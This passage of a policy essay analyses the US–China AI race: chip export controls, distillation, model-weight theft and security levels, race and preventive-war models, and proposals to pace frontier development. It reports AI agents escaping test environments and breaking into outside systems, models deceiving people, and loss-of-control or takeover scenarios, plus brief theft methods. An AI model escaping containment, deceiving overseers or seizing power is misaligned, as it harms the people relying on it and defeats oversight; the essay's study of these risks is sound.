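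Before the new rule, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, so they didn't need to smuggle them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that officials began to map this renting in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Much of the computing took place in huge data centres in Malaysia. Michael Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, argues that the US government had chosen this arrangement, and for good reasons. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting such loopholes. The new rule has already had an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks put loans for data centres there on hold. But they note that a Chinese company may still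 build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad.

American chips also help Chinese companies find customers. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the data centres behind America's advantage in cloud computing also help Chinese models spread. Limiting who may rent chips for training does not prevent an Indonesian or American firm from running a free Chinese model on American chips.

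### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can distill a rival's model using only the model's answers to a large number of questions, without access to the rival's computers. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in 2015 as a way for a company to shrink its own models, and developers still use it for that.

Copying answers can be far cheaper than discovering how to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost under half a million dollars in total. Outsiders can't check the accusation, and Anthropic wants legal protection from copying.

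Researchers disagree about how much ability a model can gain through distillation. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but became little more accurate on tasks those answers did not cover. DeepSeek's work suggests a larger effect for reasoning. In 2025 it trained a medium-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most written by its R1 model. The Qwen model then solved 73 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent for a similar model that had learned by trial and error. R1 had shown its reasoning step by step, which helps to explain why American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning.

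A student model still has to start from a capable base model, and it can learn only what its teacher's outputs reveal. Distillation therefore helps a follower stay close behind the leader more than it helps the follower overtake. It could become less useful if companies keep their strongest models for their own research, because outsiders couldn't query them.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets all of the model's capabilities without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to bugging a building. They also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

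| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state's top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought companies could not reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. Companies have published goals below that level. The standard Anthropic put into force in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who specifically target the company, so it falls somewhat short of level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy recommended level 2 for models that could seriously help someone make weapons of mass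 destruction and level 4 for models that could automate AI research.

Outsiders can't tell whether the companies meet even these goals. California's frontier AI law makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, but these descriptions don't show whether the protections work. At the federal level, the same BIS rule that restricted renting formally abolished a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The control would not have stopped thieves, but it would have covered companies that move their models to poorly guarded data centres abroad.

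Because a model's weights are so large, a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its computers. Copying two trillion bytes takes under three minutes at 100 gigabits a second, but more than two weeks at 10 megabits a second, which gives security staff time to notice the theft. Such a limit doesn't protect a better training method if its description is short enough to memorise.

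### Papers, open models and people

Physicists faced a similar problem with nuclear fission. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists tested impure graphite, decided graphite was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. The secrecy probably delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

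Until recently, AI developers published freely. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and developers everywhere used it. Google gave up an advantage, though it also gained from others' improvements. An open-weight release gives away more, because it ends the developer's lead in whatever that model can do. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted a Meta model for military use. Since the best open models are now Chinese, much of this knowledge currently flows from China to the United States, and American developers can study DeepSeek's methods as easily as other Chinese developers can.

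A lead in AI can leak through employees, who know things their companies don't publish. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was starting a business in China. He had got past Google's defences by pasting the material into a note-taking app and saving it as PDF files. Most people who change jobs steal nothing, but they inevitably take their experience with them.

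A country can also drive such people away. Qian Xuesen came from China to study in the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the American government withdrew his security clearance because it believed he had been a communist, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then began deportation proceedings, but kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, while the two countries were negotiating over prisoners.

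Qian then led China's missile programme, which fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. Dan Kimball, a former US navy secretary, called the American treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China might have built missiles without him, since it had Soviet designs and, until 1960, Soviet advisers. But the five-year delay protected only the details of 1950 rockets, and the United States lost a man who could train a generation of engineers.

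The same mistake is possible in AI, where many of the researchers at American companies come from China. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which targeted economic espionage, brought several weak cases against academics. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 American researchers of Chinese descent and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Far fewer will probably leave, but a company that treated all its Chinese employees as suspects could lose more from departures than from espionage.

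### Secrecy against scrutiny

Most defences against theft limit how many people know a secret. A company aiming at level 5 would vet its staff, divide its projects into sealed compartments, disconnect its best systems from the internet and monitor what employees copy. Each step would hinder both spies and employees who wanted to warn the public. Under Grimes's formula, a leak becomes less likely when fewer people know the secret, whether it would go to Beijing or to a newspaper.

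Secrecy around the atomic bomb project worked better against its overseers than against Soviet spies. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about the huge sums the army was spending near Pasco, Washington, where it was building reactors to make plutonium. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop inquiring, and he did. By then, Klaus Fuchs was already passing bomb research to Soviet intelligence.

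AI companies face the same temptation to hide their failures along with their designs. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. *The New York Times*, which revealed the theft more than a year later, reported that the company told its staff but not the public or the FBI. According to the newspaper, OpenAI kept the theft private because it thought the hacker had no link to a foreign government. Disclosure might have helped other thieves, but customers and legislators would also have learned how well OpenAI guarded a technology it described as dangerous.

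Much of what rivals would most like to steal, such as a model's weights and training code, is of little use to the public. Voters need to know what the model can do, what has gone wrong, who may give it orders and which safeguards its owner has switched off. But a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks would help both regulators and rivals, and officials can use the need to protect real secrets as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts. Inspectors with security clearances could read the sensitive material, but the public would have to trust them, and a government that chose the inspectors could pick friendly ones.

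Scrutiny can also protect a lead. For months, the Commerce Department had the power to blacklist Megaspeed, and its files were closed to Nvidia's critics and the public. It acted only after the public learned from leaks that the investigation had stalled.

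## Does trying to stay ahead make a catastrophe more likely?

When a country works to stay ahead, its rivals may skip safety work to catch up, which puts pressure on the leader to skip some of its own. If they expect the leader to become unbeatable, they may attack while they still can. Trying to stay ahead could therefore cause a worse disaster than the one its supporters want to prevent.

### How a race wears away caution

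*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

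Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability is higher by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the weaker team can overtake it only by going just below s − D. Overtaking is then worth almost s − D to the weaker team, because that is the chance that its own system would be safe. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. So the weaker team will overtake if

s − D > (1 − e)s

which is the same as s > D/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only

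s = D/e

up to the maximum of 1. With D at 0.2 and enmity at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, it is 60 percent. Once D is as large as e, the leader can be fully safe. The weaker team never actually overtakes, and nobody wants a disaster. The leader cuts its own precautions because it knows that the other team could win by cutting further.

D is the lead divided by the extra time that full safety precautions would take. If they would take a year, the present American lead of about half a year gives a D of 0.5. That would be enough for complete safety if enmity were 0.5, but at maximum enmity it would leave a 50% chance of disaster. If full precautions took only three months, the same lead would be more than enough at either level of enmity. Nobody knows how long they would take, or whether anyone yet knows how to make such a system safe, even with unlimited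 time.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table shows results calculated from their formulas for teams with maximum enmity and random capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
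| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. Information about rivals raises it too, because a team that can see a rival just behind it has a clear reason to cut corners. But if each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely, more teams can make the race safer, since the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

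The finding about information is sensitive to the model's assumptions. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) uses a related model in which states compete less when they discover a wide gap in their capabilities. In that model, openness about capabilities is usually safer than each state knowing only its own, except when a small lead is enough to decide the race. Trager also notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and too little into safety.

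### Why both sides can cite the model

Supporters of a democratic lead can point to D, because a longer lead lets the leader take more care, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue. In the worst case, when D is zero, the leader can't take any precautions without falling behind. On this view, export controls and better security against theft make AI safer as well as America stronger.

Opponents can point to enmity (e), because some ways of lengthening a lead also make the rival more hostile. If chip controls raise the lead (D) from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.33, so the controls make a disaster more likely. A lead gained through better research might raise enmity less than an equal lead gained by denying a rival chips. Since nobody has measured enmity on this scale, we can't use the model to decide whether the controls are worth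 it.

The model assumes that nobody would prefer a disaster to losing, but some officials may be hostile enough to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

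The model is too pessimistic in another way, since it assumes that all safety work slows developers down. Customers want AI systems that reliably follow instructions, so some of that work pays for itself. Safety and speed conflict most over precautions that customers don't notice, such as delaying a training run to investigate a warning sign.

### The capable laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two competing states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version if it has one, or wait until it understands the technology better. A disaster hurts both states, and both consider it worse than losing.

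They find that when a technology becomes safer, states may respond by deploying more powerful versions sooner. In one example with low enmity, a weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. The leader and the laggard both wait if the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent. If engineers reduce that risk from 21 to 16 percent, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and on the paper's numbers the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17. Further safety improvements reduce the overall risk, because the states have no bolder option left. Safety research can therefore make disaster more likely, but only where states would otherwise have held back.

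In the same model, the risk can be higher when a hostile laggard is moderately behind than when the race is close. Such a laggard may gamble on a technology it barely understands because that is its only chance of winning, whereas if it caught up, it could compete with a safer version. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by taking a short cut. A laggard with no hope of winning gives up, which keeps the risk low.

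An American lead of several years might persuade China to stop competing for the frontier, but a lead of one year might only make it more reckless. A half-year lead over a capable rival, with relations as bad as they are, looks closer to the dangerous middle than to either end. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't be used to estimate how many months would be too many or too few. Stafford and colleagues warn against relying on it to deliberately widen or narrow gaps. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model more enmity never reduces the risk.

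### Attacking before the window closes

A rival that can't catch up might consider a preventive attack, which means striking now because it expects the leader to become too strong later. War is destructive, so some peaceful bargain should leave both sides better off. Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational states can still fail to agree on one because of a commitment problem, in which the state that is gaining power can't guarantee that it will honour the terms once it is stronger.

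Fearon imagines a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, that divide something valuable between them in every period. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up to avoid a war. B knows this in advance, and attacks now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the cost of war to B, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the value B puts on the next period compared with this one.

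Suppose each period is a year, δ is 0.9, and each side would have an even chance of winning a war today. If A's chance is about to rise to 56 percent, B attacks only if its losses from war would be less than the value of holding everything in dispute for about five months. If A's chance is about to rise to 60 percent, B attacks even if its losses would be worth up to four years of holding everything. The limit stays at four years even if A's chance will rise further, because A can't take more than everything in dispute.

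In this account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. Better intelligence would not prevent the attack, since the two states already agree about which is gaining on the other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that seem different. An AI that greatly speeds up research might cause such a shift. Bertrand Russell reasoned similarly about the Soviet bomb, except that he wanted the state with the nuclear monopoly to act before losing it.

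The leader could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The promise would have to bind a future government with far more power than the present one. A penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial once AI had multiplied the country's economy. New leaders might take office, power might change the current ones, and voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Citizens trust democracy partly because they can replace their leaders, but this also means a foreign government can't be sure that the next president will keep this one's word.

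Patell and Guest think reassurance may still work, because rivals will probably be uncertain. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone total dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would want to crush them. Slightly more confidence could then be enough to prevent an attack, and it might only have to last until the rival caught up. But some statements by supporters of a democratic lead undermine reassurance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives Beijing and Moscow a clear reason to worry about their security.

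Katzke and Futerman think the leader could escape the danger of attack in only three circumstances. Its rivals might not understand what such an AI could do, but then they would not be racing. The leader might hide its progress, but a project of this size uses too much electricity and too many people and chips to stay hidden. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for the leader to have time for caution. The lead also won't last unless the leader stops spies from stealing the technology, and stopping them makes an attack more tempting.

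Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of war is low. They also think that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one, so the attacker might be the leader. The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports the first conclusion. The Kennedy administration discussed attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and sounded out the Soviet Union, which wasn't interested. China tested its bomb the next year. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it then began a larger secret programme.

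The United States and China can both retaliate, and either would lose far more in a nuclear war than four years' worth of almost anything. Rendall and colleagues add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack. They also report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent adversary. If so, the loser of an AI race could still deter an invasion and would have much less reason to start a war.

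Smaller attacks are easier to imagine. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. A government might hope that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on a few buildings would stay limited, and some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would deter both sides from racing. Katzke and Futerman worry that hoping for a limited war makes war more likely. Rendall and colleagues also warn that because AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile stockpile, each side could go into a crisis over Taiwan believing that it would win.

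### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have misjudged their rivals even when there were physical things to count. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and hinting that Germany was already interested. The fear was reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, soon joined the German army's uranium project. But in 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept the project small. Its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

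In November 1944, American investigators found strong evidence in a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the American bomb project because of the German threat, left Los Alamos soon afterwards. Almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory never worked harder than it did after the surrender. The war with Japan was still going on, and the project had acquired its own momentum and a new purpose, which was to gain influence over the Soviet Union.

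The scientists had also considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, a possibility Edward Teller raised in 1942. Later calculations showed that it would not, but Stafford and colleagues write that some worry remained until the first test. Katzke and Futerman quote a remark by Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. Fear of Germany had started the race, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945, so that fear could no longer justify whatever risk remained.

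The missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviets would have. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force had an interest in high estimates because it wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy used the alleged gap in his 1960 campaign for president. Secret flights by U-2 spy planes gave President Dwight Eisenhower good reason to doubt the gap, but he didn't want to reveal what the planes had photographed.

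In September 1961, satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. The United States had more, as well as missiles on submarines, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a Pentagon official announced publicly that the United States was well ahead. A year later Khrushchev was putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which nearly caused a nuclear war. Many historians think he did so partly to offset the American lead, which the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to produce.

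Governments may need to act on a threat before they have proof. If Germany had made a serious effort, waiting for certainty could have been disastrous. But in both cases the race continued after the evidence for it had collapsed, and in the missile case the people who exaggerated the threat often benefited from doing so.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, suspects that something similar is happening now. Many Americans say that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it to earlier cases in which foreign threats were exaggerated by groups that had inside information and stood to gain. They note that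 neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that selling H200 chips to China is odd behaviour for America if it believes it is in a race for dominance.

Talk of an AI race is common. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, and Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements could bring about the race they describe, because a Chinese official who reads them has reason to ask for a similar programme. American companies could then cite that programme as evidence for their original claim that there was a race.

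The critics' argument is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. The companies are plainly competing to build better models. DeepSeek has said it wants to build human-level AI, and the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of servers shows how badly Chinese developers want American chips. But that doesn't show that the Communist Party has decided to build superintelligence as fast as possible. It might have a secret programme, and the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that governments' public statements can't always be trusted. But the fact that such programmes are kept secret isn't evidence that China has one.

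If China is mainly trying to spread useful AI through its economy, as its large number of industrial robots suggests, an American crash programme would be responding to a race that had not begun. But a Chinese company could build something dangerous without any order from Beijing. Export controls would slow such a company whatever its motives, but they would also encourage the Chinese government to treat AI as a contest for survival.

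### Can anyone win?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and that nobody is likely to learn how before someone in the race builds one. The first country to build it would then lose control of it, and no other country could control it either. A democracy gains nothing by building it first if the AI takes power instead of its government. This objection doesn't depend on China's intentions. Tegmark, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so his conclusion suits his organisation.

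Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without assuming that control is impossible. They start from the assumption that justifies the race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that three dangers grow with that advantage. If the system could defeat every army in the world, losing control of it would be catastrophic. For one country to pull so far ahead, AI would also have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. And if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens.

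This is a good argument against treating the race as simply a matter of national defence. It is weaker against people who expect AI to be very useful to armies without making them invincible. In their view, a lead has some value and losing control of one system need not end the world, so they have less reason to race at all costs and less reason to fear the result of racing.

A country that takes the risk of losing control seriously might still race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States refrains. Because it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. But American restraint might lower the chance of a Chinese project, because Chinese developers rely partly on American chips and on copying American models, and because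 a government that isn't afraid of losing has less reason to hurry. If that chance fell to 5 percent, restraint would be the safer choice.

They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it believed that the other would too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is the better choice if

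10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one in nine. The conclusion is very sensitive to the value of winning alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, a country would need better than even odds that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, racing would always be better, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

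Much of the disagreement depends on how good it would be to win alone. People who think the winner would probably lose control of its AI will see a trust dilemma, while those who expect to control it and use it well will see a prisoner's dilemma or simply a prize. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a set of game models from RAND, likewise suggests that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. Experts disagree about how large those risks are. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043.

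Supporters of a lead reply that the critics are comparing a race with mutual restraint, when the real choice may be between a race with a clear leader and a close one. If China keeps going regardless of what the United States does, an American decision to stop trying to lead would produce a tie, which is the worst case in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. On this view, people who fear losing control should want a longer lead, since the leader can use part of it to work on safety.

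The reply is strong if the rival will not slow down, the lead can become long enough to matter, and the leader will use it to work on safety. The evidence for each is mixed. China might slow down if America did. America's lead has stayed close to half a year despite four years of chip controls, though it might have been shorter without them. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent AI would share human aims. Another reason for doubt, from Stafford and colleagues, is that a capable rival that is falling behind may take risks that an equal would not.

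The reply also leaves out the closest race, which is between American companies. For a company deciding whether to delay a model, the relevant D is its lead over the nearest competitor, which may be only weeks. Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February partly because of the example of its competitors, most of them American. Enmity between American companies is presumably lower than between the United States and China, which reduces the risk, and one law could bind them all. Without such a law, even if the United States leads China by six months, no single company can safely use that time.

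## What can a leader do with its lead?

A lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it well. The leader can slow down to make its own systems safe, build defences before rivals can attack, or bargain for an agreement.

### Slowing down by the size of the lead

In his September essay, Amodei describes pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have. Companies would keep training new models in the meantime. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers had little to study. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

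But Bauschard reports that Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Their current lead of about half a year therefore allows at most half of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for. The full delay would require a longer lead, or China slowing down too.

To see how the rule works, suppose the American companies are L months ahead, measured in months of progress at their full speed. They then slow to a fraction s of that speed, while China continues at the American companies' full speed. The gap closes by 1 − s months each month, and the American companies gain the same amount of time for safety work. By the time China catches up, the companies have gained L months, whether they slowed a lot for a short time or a little for a long time. At half speed, for example, a six-month lead lasts a year and gives them six months for safety work.

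Leaks make it buy less. If stolen secrets and distillation start giving China an extra k months of progress every month, on top of whatever already helps it keep up, the time gained falls to

L(1 − s) / (1 − s + k)

The table applies this to a six-month lead, with the American companies at half speed.

| What happens in China | Months until it draws level | Months gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
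| It keeps its old pace | 12 | 6 |
| Leaks add a quarter of a month's progress each month | 8 | 4 |
| The same leaks, and spies steal the best model's weights after four months | 4 | 2 |
| 40 percent of its progress depends on American progress and slows with it | 20 | 10 |

The last row uses tilmanr and Schaeffer's argument that an American slowdown would also slow China, to the extent that China relies on American work. Leaks can therefore lengthen or shorten the time a leader gains. A Chinese company that copies each new American model has less to copy when American companies slow down, but a thief who takes an unreleased model gets months of progress at once. If leaks continue at a steady rate whatever the leader does, a gentle slowdown wastes more of the lead than a sharp one, because China benefits from the leaks for longer.

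In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and wants companies to use the time gained from pacing to improve their security. But Parrack also thinks that measuring the lead in months understates how much of it the United States can give up. The country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. The company could give up some of its lead, then use twice as much compute on research as its rival to pull ahead again, with more than 40 percent of its compute left for safety and security.

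This is encouraging if the figures are right, but the lead in public models has not grown as they would suggest, probably because copying offsets much of the American advantage in compute. Parrack also assumes that pacing makes AI safer, and considers only whether the United States has a large enough lead to do it.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, so it could improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues.

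Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The forecasters compare when dangerous capabilities arrive with and without the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

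The six-week delay amounts to only a few days in the estimate, largely because Anthropic continues its research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving training methods, so the postponed run should start from a better position. For the same reason, Anthropic loses little of its lead. The delay may still be worthwhile because six weeks of security work could prevent theft of the finished model, a benefit the estimate doesn't include.

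Keeping a finished model out of research has a larger effect in the same simulations, because each model then starts helping with its successor later. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
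|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait are on the high side, since they assume the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. They are also very uncertain. But if they are roughly right and Chinese developers don't also wait, Amodei's proposed law could use up most of a half-year lead by itself.

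Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States could manage alone. Amodei is more optimistic about what a year or two would achieve. People who disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe will therefore disagree about whether the extra time the present lead provides would help much.

### Would a company actually spend its lead?

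Amodei's rule compares the United States with China, but the company that has to slow down is usually more worried about a competitor in the same city. By its own account, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set one off that November by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic had delayed the race by a few months at most, and had lost the chance to be first.

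Anthropic has drawn much the same lesson. In a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Stephen Downes quotes the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. This may be true, but it's also convenient for the company in front. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead a race to better safety, and so draws its competitors into both races. Amodei says that a company can still set a good example from second place, though with less effect.

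Companies have slowed down after something went wrong. OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled a release after its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. Parrack estimates that such setbacks have delayed at least one frontier company by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might take no longer overall. That is plausible, but pausing to repair damage after an accident is different from using a lead, which means stopping before an accident while competitors continue.

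An agreement among the American companies would remove much of the problem. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult, and competition law is one obstacle. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Leicht and Singer (2026) explain that the companies would first have to agree on what to limit, such as their models' abilities or the compute they use for research. They would also need a way to check compliance. Leicht warns that nearly as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused.

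The government could compel that developer, but Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump rejected the companies' calls and that Congress was divided. Trump sees AI leadership as a competition with China and wants little regulation. An American government that values the lead mainly for its own sake is unlikely to make companies give up any of it.

### Defences that cannot attack

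Drexler wanted the leading democracies to use their head start to build active shields, automatic defences with built-in limits that restrict or prevent their use for attack. He imagined microscopic machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. The machines would have to act without waiting for orders, because replicators might spread faster than people could respond. They would also have to be in place before anyone built such replicators, which only a leader could arrange.

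The limits on attack may not make the shields acceptable to everyone else, as intended, because even a purely defensive system can help an aggressor by protecting it from retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. When President Ronald Reagan offered in 1986 to share a future missile shield, Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously because the Americans would not even share milking machines.

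Project Glasswing has been the nearest thing to an active shield in AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Through the project, Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar one. The partners named at the launch included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations got access.

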